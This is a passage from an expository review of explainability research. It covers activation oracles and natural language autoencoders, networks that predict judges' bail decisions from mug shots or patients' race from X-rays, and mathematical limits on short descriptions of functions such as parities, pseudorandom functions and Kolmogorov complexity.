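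Good reconstruction does not show that a description is correct either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing its role incorrectly. A wrong description could work like a catalogue number if the rebuilding model has learned which activation goes with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the input from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This suggests that truth helps, but the pattern was noisy, and it covers only claims that people can check against the input, which they cannot do for claims about the target model's beliefs.

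### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these tools with a text-only baseline on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min," but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b."

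The researchers collected over a thousand claims of this kind for each of two target models, Gemma and Qwen. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. In the baseline, Opus saw only the conversation. In the other conditions, it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

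None of the tools improved its predictions. Across a range of settings on Gemma, AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, and three had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this result.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but rarely connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's outputs contained an explicit statement of the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the claims where the edit did affect the behaviour. The researchers suggest that activations may not contain such links, that current tools may fail to extract them, or that Opus may need better instructions for using the tools. They also don't know how well any tool could do, because some effects may be unpredictable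 until someone tries the edit.

The same team questioned whether natural language autoencoders suggest causes that people would otherwise miss. They took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated, including one in which Claude answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. For every behaviour, both models named the right cause within three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts.

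### A text-only reader of equal strength

The comparison depends heavily on which model reads the input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate with descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than with the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate with only the text than Qwen was with either.

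Under Li and colleagues' definition, the descriptions contained privileged information, because prompting Qwen did not recover it as well. The information was in the text, though, and a more capable model such as Opus could find it there. The result is useful for learning what Qwen represents internally about an author, but asking Opus is a better way to find out the author's native language.

Training may also have given the descriptions an advantage. The describing model had been trained to summarise texts from their activations, while the Qwen that read the original text had no comparable training. A fairer baseline would be a second copy of Qwen trained on the same task, with the text as input instead of the activations.

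Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried a baseline of this kind early in their project. It did about as well as their oracle, but they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. They also compared an oracle with an untrained reader, Qwen given the full text, by asking why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original activation oracle scored higher than Qwen when it had the activations for the last 50 tokens, with 2.10 out of 5. It scored 1.26 with the activation for the last token alone.

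Bauer and colleagues also test the oracle on activations for identical tokens that followed different earlier passages, and check whether its answers differ in a meaningful way. An oracle that recovered only those tokens would give the same answer each time. But an oracle could still pass by recovering the earlier passages, so the test does not replace a comparison with a trained reader that has access to the whole text.

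## Mug shots and X-rays that told models more than experts could name

The models in the earlier cases worked with text, so an explainer could point to the words a model responded to. Image models respond to pixels, which don't have meanings of their own as words do. In two well-known studies, neural networks learned to predict things from images that people looking at the same images could barely predict, if at all. The network in one study used mug shots to predict which defendants a judge would jail, and the networks in the other used X-rays and other scans to predict a patient's race.

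In both studies, the researchers listed features that might account for the predictions and tested how much of the signal those features explained. Most of it remained unexplained.

### Predicting judges from mug shots

American judges usually decide within two days of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, modelled these decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Mullainathan had also helped devise completeness, the measure on which share of signal is based.

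Their data cover 51,751 arrests between 2017 and 2020, and judges jailed the defendant in a little under a quarter of them. The two economists trained their models on 22,696 cases and tested them on 9,604 others. They left the rest untouched until a journal had accepted the paper, then repeated the analysis on those cases and got similar results.

One model, made of decision trees, used the current charge, prior record, age and sex. The other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mug shot. A weighted average of the two predicted the judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.780, and the mug-shot network alone had an AUC of 0.625. With guessing as the floor and the combined model as the ceiling, the network's share of signal is

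(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 0.125 / 0.280, or about 45 percent

The share measured by R² is 0.03 / 0.11, or 27 percent. The paper's claim that the face accounts for a quarter to nearly a half of the predictable variation comes from these two figures. Most of the variation is not predictable, since even the combined model has an R² of only 0.11. The shares also don't measure what the photograph adds to the written record, because the network can infer a defendant's sex from the photograph and the record already lists it.

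The effect is still large. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted risk of being jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest, compared with a difference of 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. The network predicts judges' decisions, not defendants' behavior. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges are making a mistake, because the face is too weakly related to rearrest to justify their reaction to it.

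### How much the known features explain

The network might have picked up only what researchers already knew. To find out, Ludwig and Mullainathan tried to predict its output from a list of known features. Age, sex and race came from official records. Online workers rated the photographs for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists have found to affect how people react to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness.

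No list of this kind can be complete, so the researchers added a catch-all measure. Other participants saw pairs of real mug shots, matched by sex, race and age group, and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed. They earned money for correct answers and could draw on anything they noticed, including things they couldn't put into words. They were right 51.4 percent of the time.

| Features used | Variation in the network's predictions explained |
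|---|---|
| Sex | 19.5% |
| + age and race | 19.9% |
| + skin tone | 20.4% |
| + four traits from psychology | 22.0% |
| + people's guesses | 22.3% |
| + "well-groomed" | 23.6% |
| + "heavy-faced" | 27.3% |

The last two rows are features that the study discovered. In the rows above them, sex accounted for nearly all of the explained variation. The other features, including those from a century of psychology research, together added less than three percentage points.

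A low figure here doesn't prove that the network found anything new about judges, because its output could contain accidental patterns from the training data. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore checked whether the output still predicted judges' decisions after they controlled for the known features. Without controls, defendants whose predicted risk was 10 points higher were 7.0 points more likely to go to jail. With all the controls, including people's guesses, the figure was 6.2 points. Most of the network's predictive power therefore came from something other than these controls.

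### Faces made to differ in one respect

Comparing real mug shots is a poor way to find the missing features. If faces varied in 100 independent yes-or-no features, two random faces would differ in about 50, most of them irrelevant. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, don't help much either. When the economists made one for a network that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a map that picked out the jaw would not show whether the jaw should be wider or narrower.

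Their own procedure has five steps:

1. Train a generator on the mug shots. One network learns to produce artificial faces while a second learns to tell them from real ones, until the artificial faces look realistic.
2. Start with a random artificial face and change it gradually in the direction that most raises or lowers the predicted risk of jail. The generator keeps each step looking like a face.
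3. Show people pairs of these faces, ask which one has the higher predicted risk, and tell them the answer each time.
4. Ask them to describe the difference.
5. Have other people rate real mug shots for the feature that came up most often, and check whether the ratings correlate with the network's predictions.

The generator is necessary because changing the pixels directly raises the prediction but produces an image that no longer looks like a face. The last step checks whether people are imagining the difference between the paired images, as they might see patterns in an inkblot. If they were, their ratings would probably not correlate with the network's output.

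The economists took no part in steps 3 to 5, so that a name could not come from one researcher's sudden insight. Three assistants who didn't know the findings sorted the descriptions into categories. This makes the naming more repeatable, though the whole procedure involves far too many choices to count as simple. HypotheSAEs, the method for finding hypotheses in text, uses a language model to name features instead.

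As a positive control, they applied the procedure to the age network. People picked the older face 97.8 percent of the time, and 81.5 percent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. This shows that the procedure can reveal a feature the network uses, although age is among the easiest features to recognise in a face.

In the study of judges, one pair of faces had predicted risks of 13 and 41 percent. The 54 participants started close to chance, as people did with real mug shots, but after 30 pairs they were right 67 percent of the time. Nearly 40 percent of them said the face with the lower predicted risk looked better groomed.

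The second round had to hold grooming constant, or people would have noticed it again. The economists paired jailed and released defendants who had similar ratings for grooming and skin tone, and trained a new network on only those pairs. Subtracting the network's estimate of grooming at each step would not have worked well, because the errors in that estimate build up over hundreds of small changes. About 22 percent of the descriptions of the new faces mentioned a wider, rounder or fuller face, which again went with a lower predicted risk.

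### What the two new features add

"Well-groomed" alone explains 2.5 percent of the variation in the original network's predictions, and "heavy-faced" alone explains 3.8 percent. Together they raise the total explained from 22.3 to 27.3 percent, an increase nearly twice as large as what all the known features except sex had added.

Noisy ratings probably make these figures too low. Two people's ratings of how well-groomed the same person looked had a correlation of only 0.14, though each test photograph had about 11 ratings. If the raters' errors were independent, the average of 11 ratings would have a reliability of

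11 × 0.14 / (1 + 10 × 0.14) = 0.64

With perfect ratings, grooming would then explain about 2.5 / 0.64, or nearly 4 percent. Better measurement alone would make the same feature look more important.

That still leaves about 73 percent of the network's output unexplained. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that some of this may be prediction error, and their figures allow a rough check. The network's output alone predicts judges' real decisions with an R² of 0.033. All the named features, old and new, reach 0.022 without the network's output and 0.039 with it, so the output adds 0.017, about half its R² alone.

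So the named features account for about half of the information about judges in the network's output, but only 27 percent of the output itself. For its size, the residual is less informative than the named part, which suggests that some of the residual is noise. The rest is real signal that no one has named yet. The economists stopped after two rounds because they wanted to demonstrate the procedure, not to explain judges fully, so nobody knows how many more features a third or tenth round would have found.

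The procedure also has limits that more rounds would not remove. It can reveal only features that the generator can draw and that people can see and describe. The economists acknowledge that it can't produce a concept people don't yet understand.

The researchers questioned 15 people who worked for a public defender or a legal aid society to see whether the new features were already common knowledge in the courts. Asked how judges decide, they mentioned criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law, but nothing about appearance except race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

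Yet the practitioners' guesses about 360 cases were as accurate as the network's predictions, with an R² of about 0.017 each. Combining them gave an R² of 0.034, almost exactly the sum, so the guesses and predictions contained mostly different information. The sample is small, but it suggests that the practitioners noticed something useful in the photographs that the network had missed. If so, the network's score understates how well a face can predict a judge's decision.

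Both new features predict judges' real decisions in addition to the network's output. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between those with the heaviest and least heavy faces. These are correlations, and Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have proved that judges react to either feature. In a separate experiment, they asked ordinary people to act as judges and randomly varied the faces. The participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced, but they weren't real judges and their decisions had no consequences.

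### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They regard race as a social rather than biological category, which makes it surprising that a scan should reveal it. Their chest X-rays came from three collections, MIMIC, CheXpert and Emory, which together cover more than 200,000 patients.

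On new chest X-rays from the same collection, AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99. It was still between 0.91 and 0.98 when a network trained on one collection made predictions about another. Networks could also make the predictions from other kinds of scan, including chest CT (0.87 to 0.96 for whole scans) and mammograms (0.81). Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, a report on removing identifying information from medical images.

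The researchers then tested a list of possible explanations in two ways. They predicted race from the candidate feature without the image, and they tested image networks after removing the feature or holding it roughly constant.

| Candidate explanation | AUC from the feature alone | AUC from images without it |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.92 to 0.99, within groups of similar body mass |
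| Disease | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.91 to 0.95, for patients with no disease found |
| Breast density | 0.54 | – |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | – |
| Average brightness of different tissues | 0.50 | – |
| Bone density | – | 0.94 to 0.96, with the brightest pixels cut off |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 | – |

The last column is the stronger evidence. A low AUC for body mass shows that body mass predicts race poorly, but the number in a patient's record may only crudely summarize the body shape visible in the image. That objection is much weaker if the network still predicts race well among patients of similar body mass.

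The combined features explain more than the paper's wording suggests, though they leave most of the signal unexplained. An AUC of 0.65 is 31 percent of the way from chance (0.5) to 0.98, a typical score for the Emory X-rays. Breast density and age get 35 percent of the way from chance to the mammogram network's 0.81.

One result on disease also fits poorly with the others. When the researchers trained a network on MIMIC images chosen so that diseases were equally common in each racial group, its AUC was only 0.75. Such balancing usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain much of the drop. But disease could also matter more than the AUC of 0.94 for healthy-looking chests suggests.

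### Blurring, filtering and cutting up the images

Gichoya and colleagues next tried to locate the cue in the image by using filters to separate broad shapes from fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps the shapes and blurs the texture, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. If race were visible only in the shape of the ribcage, for instance, the high-pass filter should have removed the cue.

With the low-pass filter, performance fell substantially only at a diameter of about 10, which left little visible detail. With the high-pass filter, performance remained high up to a diameter of 100, although at that setting the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

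Adding noise lowered AUC more, to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. AUC stayed above 0.95 in images shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and some signal remained even at 4 by 4.

No single part of the image was essential. The researchers divided the X-rays into nine squares and found that removing any one of them hardly changed performance. In most cases, one square alone worked almost as well as the whole image. Networks predicted race better from the area outside the lungs than from the lungs, and best from the whole image. Covering the regions that saliency maps had highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

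In the paper's discussion, the researchers write that they couldn't identify any specific feature that explained the performance, and that a combination of the features they tested and others might be partly responsible. In the abstract, they make the bolder claim that they showed the detection is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race." Their tests support the first statement but not the second, which would require a complete list of possible proxies that nobody has.

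Some people have proposed making medical AI fairer by removing the features that reveal race. Gichoya and colleagues think this may be impossible for medical images because the information is so hard to isolate, and they recommend checking each model's performance by race instead. That advice holds even if someone later finds the cue, since a cue spread over the whole image would still be hard to remove.

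### Later work on the missing cue

According to the workshop summary, the explanation is unknown but might involve differences in general health and disease severity. Researchers later found two more promising leads, which *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes in its review of the follow-up studies.

The first possible explanation is the overall distribution of grey shades. A group that included one of Gichoya's co-authors counted the pixels of each shade in an X-ray, discarded the image, and could still predict race from the counts. Decision trees given only such counts have reached an AUC of about 0.77. In Gichoya and colleagues' tests, average brightness had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, so brightness had seemed uninformative. The data and methods differ, but the contrast suggests that brightness does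 carry information about race and that the average was too crude a summary to show it.

The second possible explanation is how technicians take the X-ray. In a 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, Lotter examined how technical settings affect models' predictions of race. Sutariya and Petersen cite the study as evidence that such settings, including the view position, are major contributors to those predictions. Lotter also reports that reducing the settings' influence made models less likely to miss disease in under-served groups.

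View position is the direction from which the machine takes the image. A patient who can stand usually faces away from the X-ray source, while one too ill to stand often faces it. If patients of one race more often arrive as emergencies, the view will be correlated with race. Gichoya and colleagues had assumed that such correlations were not a problem in MIMIC and CheXpert, because each collection came from one place with the same procedures for everyone. They also found that networks still worked on images from a single machine. But one hospital or one machine can take several views, so view position could still differ by race.

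"Major contributor" is not a share of signal, and Sutariya and Petersen don't give one. Simple arithmetic shows that view position can't be the whole answer, however. For a yes-or-no feature,

AUC = 0.5 + (share of one group with the feature − share of the other group with it) / 2

If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another had the bedside view, the view alone would give an AUC of 0.60. An AUC of 0.97 would require the two shares to differ by 94 percentage points. Exposure, other settings and image processing could add to the view's effect, as could real differences in health or anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen still describe the cue as diffuse, so in 2026 it remained only partly explained.

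In their own experiment, they instead measured how much information about race a network picks up when it learns to diagnose disease. They trained a network on MIMIC to recognise diseases, froze it, and trained a small classifier to predict race from its internal numbers. Because of Lotter's findings, they used only frontal images. The AUC for race was 0.639 on MIMIC and 0.623 on CheXpert.

These scores are far below the 0.97 that Gichoya and colleagues found, but they trained entire networks to find race, while Sutariya and Petersen's network had learned to find disease. A disease network can lose a great deal of the information about race in an X-ray, so the lower scores don't mean that the cue had mostly disappeared.

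Sutariya and Petersen then cropped the images to a rectangle around the lungs. On CheXpert, this lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593, about a quarter of the way to chance, and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered it further, to 0.566, but also made diagnosis worse. On MIMIC, neither change had much effect. Part of the signal may therefore lie outside the lungs, as Gichoya and colleagues also found, but the evidence that cropping removes it comes from only one of the two collections.

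Even when a network's internal numbers contain information about race, its diagnoses may not depend on it. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues, who compared networks trained to detect disease in X-rays with a baseline trained only on everyday photographs. Race was about as easy to predict from the baseline's internal numbers as from those of the disease networks, so training on X-rays had probably added little. Much as with random features in sparse autoencoders, the information was already in the input. Glocker and colleagues also found that differences in diagnostic performance between racial groups tended to disappear once they accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

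*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a large general-purpose model on chest X-rays from five collections. The model missed disease more often in Black patients and some other groups, and these gaps were larger than the radiologists'. The model's internal numbers also contained much more information about race than radiologists could detect in the X-rays, but this doesn't prove that the model used that information to make its diagnoses.

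### Why eliminating known features proves little

Both original studies showed that a list of known features was incomplete, but neither showed that the predictions have no explanation. Researchers then added a useful feature to each list, in the same paper for the judges and a year or two later for the X-rays.

Testing features one at a time can miss a good explanation that combines many weak features. Suppose a network takes a majority vote of 25 independent cues, each right 60 percent of the time. The vote is right about 85 percent of the time. A researcher who tests any one cue alone finds it weak, and removing that cue still leaves the network right about 84 percent of the time. Both tests seem to rule out every cue, although the 25 together are the complete explanation. The X-ray results look somewhat similar, since one ninth of the image was often sufficient and no particular ninth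 was necessary.

Both studies avoided this mistake by testing all their listed features together. Ludwig and Mullainathan used the features to predict the network's output, so their 27 percent measures fidelity. But Gichoya and colleagues used them to predict patients' race, so their combined AUC of 0.65 measures accuracy.

The two residuals also differ in how much of them is likely to be noise. Judges' decisions are so hard to predict that some of what the mug-shot network learned is probably noise, which no list of facial features should be expected to explain. The X-ray model's AUC of 0.98 leaves almost no room for such noise, so nearly all of the gap between 0.65 and 0.98 must be real information about race in the X-rays, even if much of it turns out to concern how hospitals take the images.

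Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that their procedure could help find the features of X-rays that lead to misdiagnosis. It could also generate pairs of X-rays that differ in predicted race. People were close to chance on real mug shots but improved quickly once the faces differed mainly in predicted risk, so radiologists' poor performance on ordinary X-rays is not a strong reason to expect the procedure to fail. If radiologists still saw no difference between the generated X-rays, the cue might be something that people can measure but not see, such as how often each shade of grey appears.

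## Functions on which simple procedures must fail

Ludwig and Mullainathan could not tell whether the unexplained part of their mug-shot network had a short explanation that nobody had thought of, and Gichoya and colleagues had the same problem with X-rays. Mathematicians can settle this question by proof for some functions. The functions in this section take a list of bits and output yes or no. Rules that use only one or two bits are right about half the time on all of them, yet some of these functions have very short descriptions and others have no short description.

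### Parity

Suppose a model reads 20 bits, each of which is on half the time, independently of the others. It outputs yes when an odd number of bits 4, 11 and 17 are on, a function called the parity of those three bits. Anyone who doesn't know the value of one of the three can only guess the output, as in Yeh and colleagues' example of a model that responds to an odd number of features. Any rule that uses only one or two bits is therefore right half the time, and so is a rule that uses every bit except bit 17. The one-line rule that uses all three bits is always right.

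A linear regression can't express the rule, and it gives every bit a weight of zero because no bit predicts the output by itself. A decision tree could state the rule exactly with eight branches, but software normally grows a tree one question at a time, picking the question that most improves the predictions. Here no first question improves them, so the software doesn't find the rule.

Trying every combination works because there are 1,140 ways to choose 3 bits out of 20, and a computer can check them all in a moment. A wrong choice agrees with the model on a random example half the time, so 20 random examples eliminate all 1,139 wrong choices about 99.9 percent of the time.

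The search soon becomes slow. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose 10 bits out of 100. Sixty examples would almost always be enough to identify the right choice, but a program that checked a million choices a second would need about 200 days to check them all. It can't get there faster by improving a partly correct guess, because a guess with nine of the ten bits right scores no better than one with none right.

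Some procedures learn only from averages, such as correlations, each measured with some error. To learn the parity of k unknown bits out of n, they need on the order of n^k averages (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*). That is roughly 8,000 for 3 bits out of 20, and 10^20 for 10 out of 100.

However, a different simple procedure solves the larger problem almost at once. Each example gives an equation in which the bits at the secret positions add up to the output, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can then find the secret positions, as Servedio explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). For 100 bits, 110 random examples are enough about 99.9 percent of the time.

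Gaussian elimination fails when outputs are noisy. If one output in five is wrong, a set of 100 equations is entirely correct only about once in 5 billion attempts. Servedio reports that nobody knows an efficient way to learn parity from noisy random examples, and that researchers commonly believe there isn't one.

Ordinary neural networks can find small parities too. Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network on inputs of 10 to 30 bits, of which 2 to 4 mattered. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps, given a suitable learning rate. In most of these networks, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Anyone who stopped training early would have seen no sign of a rule to learn, even though the weights had been moving steadily towards it.

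### When the explainer can choose the inputs

These difficulties arise when the explainer has to work from random examples. People who study a black-box model can often choose its inputs, which makes parity easy. They can record the output for any input, then flip the bits one at a time. The output changes only when they flip a secret bit, so 21 outputs are enough for 20 bits, and 101 for 100 bits.

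A real model might follow a parity rule only some of the time. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, published in 1989, handles this case. It chooses which inputs to test and finds every parity rule that agrees with a function on slightly more than half of all inputs, as *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains.

*Marton's conjecture in polynomial time* (2026) does something similar for quadratic rules, which can also depend on whether the number of certain pairs with both bits on is odd or even. An earlier algorithm for quadratic rules needed few outputs but about 2^n steps, too many to run for 100 bits. The new algorithm's running time grows only as a power of n. It may therefore be practical now to find a quadratic rule that was impractical to find in 2025, although the rule is no simpler.

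### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function can be computed quickly by anyone who has its secret key, but its outputs look random to everyone else, even if they choose the inputs. More exactly, it belongs to a family of functions, one for each key. No efficient observer can tell a randomly chosen member of the family from a truly random function, even by requesting outputs for chosen inputs. "Efficient" means that the observer's running time grows no faster than some power of the key's length.

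It follows that no efficient observer can predict the function. Suppose an efficient explainer could study a pseudorandom function and then predict 60 percent of its outputs on new inputs. Anyone could use that explainer to test an unknown function. Its predictions would be right about half the time on a truly random function, so a score of 60 percent would distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, which by definition no efficient test can do.

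The function still has a short description. If the key has 128 bits, a few pages of code and 32 hexadecimal digits specify every output. A few hundred outputs would normally contain enough information to identify the key, but finding it by trying keys one at a time could require up to 3.4 × 10^38 attempts. At a billion billion keys a second, that would take about 11 trillion years.

All this assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which is unproven. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Servedio points out that pseudorandom functions could not exist if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. An efficient program could then find a short description that fitted the outputs. Most researchers think P and NP are different.

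Even someone who had the key would probably not feel they understood the function. They could compute any output, but they couldn't anticipate one without running the code. A short, exact description can still leave a person with no sense of what the function will output.

### Random tables

A counting argument proves that most functions have no short description. A yes-or-no function of 10 bits is a table with 1,024 rows, one for each input, and a yes or no in each row. There are 2^1024 such tables but only 2^100 − 1 descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so hardly any table can have an exact description that short. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses the same count to put an upper limit on how many functions can have an explanation simple enough for people.

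The argument also works for approximate descriptions. Suppose a description only has to agree with the table on 75 percent of the rows. It then covers every table that differs from its own predictions in at most 256 rows. The number of these tables is at most

2^(1024 × H(¼)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(¼) is about 0.811, so each description covers fewer than 2^831 tables. All the descriptions under 100 bits together cover fewer than 2^100 × 2^831 = 2^931 of the 2^1024 tables, which is less than one in 2^93, or about one in 10^28.

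If someone fills in a table by tossing a coin for each row, then almost certainly no description under 100 bits will therefore agree with the table on 75 percent of its rows. Writing down the answers for half the rows and guessing the rest can reach 75 percent, but takes 512 bits. A more efficient code could use fewer, but most tables need at least about 190.

The argument gets weaker as the required agreement falls. At about 68 percent, the same calculation no longer rules out descriptions under 100 bits. There are so many of these descriptions that one may fit a random table fairly well by luck. A 100-bit description that agrees with 65 percent of a 1,024-row table is therefore poor evidence of any pattern in the table if its author could use the whole table to write it.

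### Why nobody can certify that a short description is missing

If a simple procedure scores 50 percent, the function could be a parity, a pseudorandom function or a random table. Knowing the length of the function's shortest possible description, called its Kolmogorov complexity, would help tell these apart. For a text, this is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and for a function, it is the length of the shortest program that computes all its outputs. For example, "01" repeated a million times is two million characters long, but a one-line program can print it.

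The choice of programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. But the translator may be thousands of bits long, which is more than the 1,024-row table. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore useful for large objects but very unreliable for small ones. The length of a human explanation also depends on the vocabulary available. A person can say in a few words that a model reacts to sarcasm, but a program that detects sarcasm would be very long.

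No general method can prove that an object has no short description, although anyone can prove that it has one by producing it. Suppose someone wrote a certifier, a 10,000-bit program that correctly certifies some objects as having no description under a million bits. A search program could then go through all possible objects, run the certifier on each, and print the first one it certifies.

The search program would consist of the certifier and perhaps 500 bits of extra code, so it would be about 10,500 bits long. Yet it would print an object that supposedly has no description under a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the certifier must either make mistakes or never issue such a certificate.

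Nearly all large tables lack a short description, by the counting argument. But no general method can prove that a particular table's shortest description is much longer than the method itself. So even if a model's behaviour had no short description, the people trying to explain it could not expect to prove that with such a method.

A failed search can prove a more limited claim. Someone who checks all 1,140 three-bit parities and finds that none matches the model has proved that the model is not a three-bit parity, but the proof covers only those parities.

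### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, use Kolmogorov complexity to prove that an AI system and its explanation can't meet four conditions at once:

- The environment is complex. On average, even the shortest program that produces the right output from the input is long.
- The model performs well, which means that it gives the right outputs a high probability.
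- People can interpret the explanation. The proof uses only the fact that such an explanation can't be extremely long.
- The explanation is completely faithful. A fixed program can recover the model's output probabilities from it, to any precision.

The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the right output for an input they both have. She sends him the explanation, and he uses it to compute the model's probabilities. She then sends the output in a code that gives likely outputs short codewords, so that an output with a probability of 1/8 takes about 3 bits. The two messages together work as a program that produces the output, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. Apart from some smaller terms, this means that

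bits in the explanation + log₂(1 / probability of the output) ≥ bits in the shortest program for the output

For example, suppose the shortest program for an answer has 10,000 bits and the model gives the answer a probability of 2^−3,000. The explanation then needs about 7,000 bits, or 1,000 characters at 7 bits each.

But 1,000 characters is only a long paragraph. For a single answer of ordinary length, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than this, because a program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it, and for one yes-or-no answer it requires almost nothing. The bound becomes demanding when the same explanation must cover many answers, which can be treated as one long output. If the right answers form a random table of 1,024 rows and the model gets them all right, the explanation needs roughly 1,024 bits, as the counting argument suggests.

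Complexity that comes from noise doesn't count either. If the right answer were a fresh string of 1,000 coin tosses each time, the shortest program that outputs it would usually be about 1,000 bits long. But even the best model could give that string a probability of only 2^−1,000, which satisfies the inequality without any explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this. Their theorem matters when the outputs are hard to compress but the model predicts them well.

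Suppose a model has memorised a directory of 10,000 seven-digit phone numbers that follow no pattern. A completely faithful explanation has to contain all the numbers, which takes about 230,000 bits. Yet most people would be satisfied with the explanation that the model looks up names in a directory. They can use it to predict how the model will respond to an unlisted name or a misprint in the directory, though not to predict any of the numbers.

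The theorem doesn't show that real environments are complex enough for its bound to matter. Suzuki and Wang call that claim a hypothesis because nobody can compute the quantity involved. Their evidence is that text generators did not work well enough until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program would perform well enough.

Suzuki and Wang also leave approximate explanations to future work. An explanation that gets one input in a billion wrong is not completely faithful, so the theorem sets no minimum length for it. They conclude that researchers should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) had already warned that explanation methods would not achieve complete faithfulness soon, if ever. Researchers were often rejecting methods because of a single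 counterexample.

Rao analyzes approximate explanations by defining, for each length k, the smallest error that any description of at most k bits can achieve. This error never rises as k grows, and it reaches zero when k equals the model's Kolmogorov complexity. Any shorter description must be wrong somewhere, but the theory doesn't establish how often. One model's error might drop to 1 percent with a 500-bit description, while another's might barely fall until the description is almost complete. People who want a useful explanation need to know which kind of model they have, and they can't learn this from the general theorems.

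### How far this applies to trained networks

The counting argument concerns functions chosen at random, and trained networks are far from random. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. The table for a function of 64 input bits has 2^64 rows, or about 1.8 × 10^19. If the model computes such a function, its parameters describe the table in about a 300-millionth of the space the table itself would take up.

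Nobody could use 56 billion bits as an explanation. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the parameters would take 14 years. Neither the counting argument nor their theorem shows whether a page of text could predict most of what the model does.

A network can compute a pseudorandom function. Servedio cites a proof by Naor and Reingold that five layers of majority gates are enough to do this, if factoring certain large numbers is hard. A majority gate outputs yes when most of its inputs are yes, which makes it similar to a simple artificial neuron. Someone could therefore build a fairly small network whose outputs no efficient explainer could predict without looking inside it.

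Training is very unlikely to produce such a network from examples of a pseudorandom function, because training is an efficient procedure and no efficient procedure can predict such a function from examples. When a network does learn to predict something well from examples, at least one feasible procedure can find the pattern, but the resulting network may still be far too large to serve as an explanation.

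Parities are a more realistic concern, since Barak and colleagues showed that ordinary training can find small ones. Training is less likely to find larger ones, unless the data contain some other clue to the rule. For 10 bits out of 100, n^k is 10^20, which is far more steps than anyone could run.

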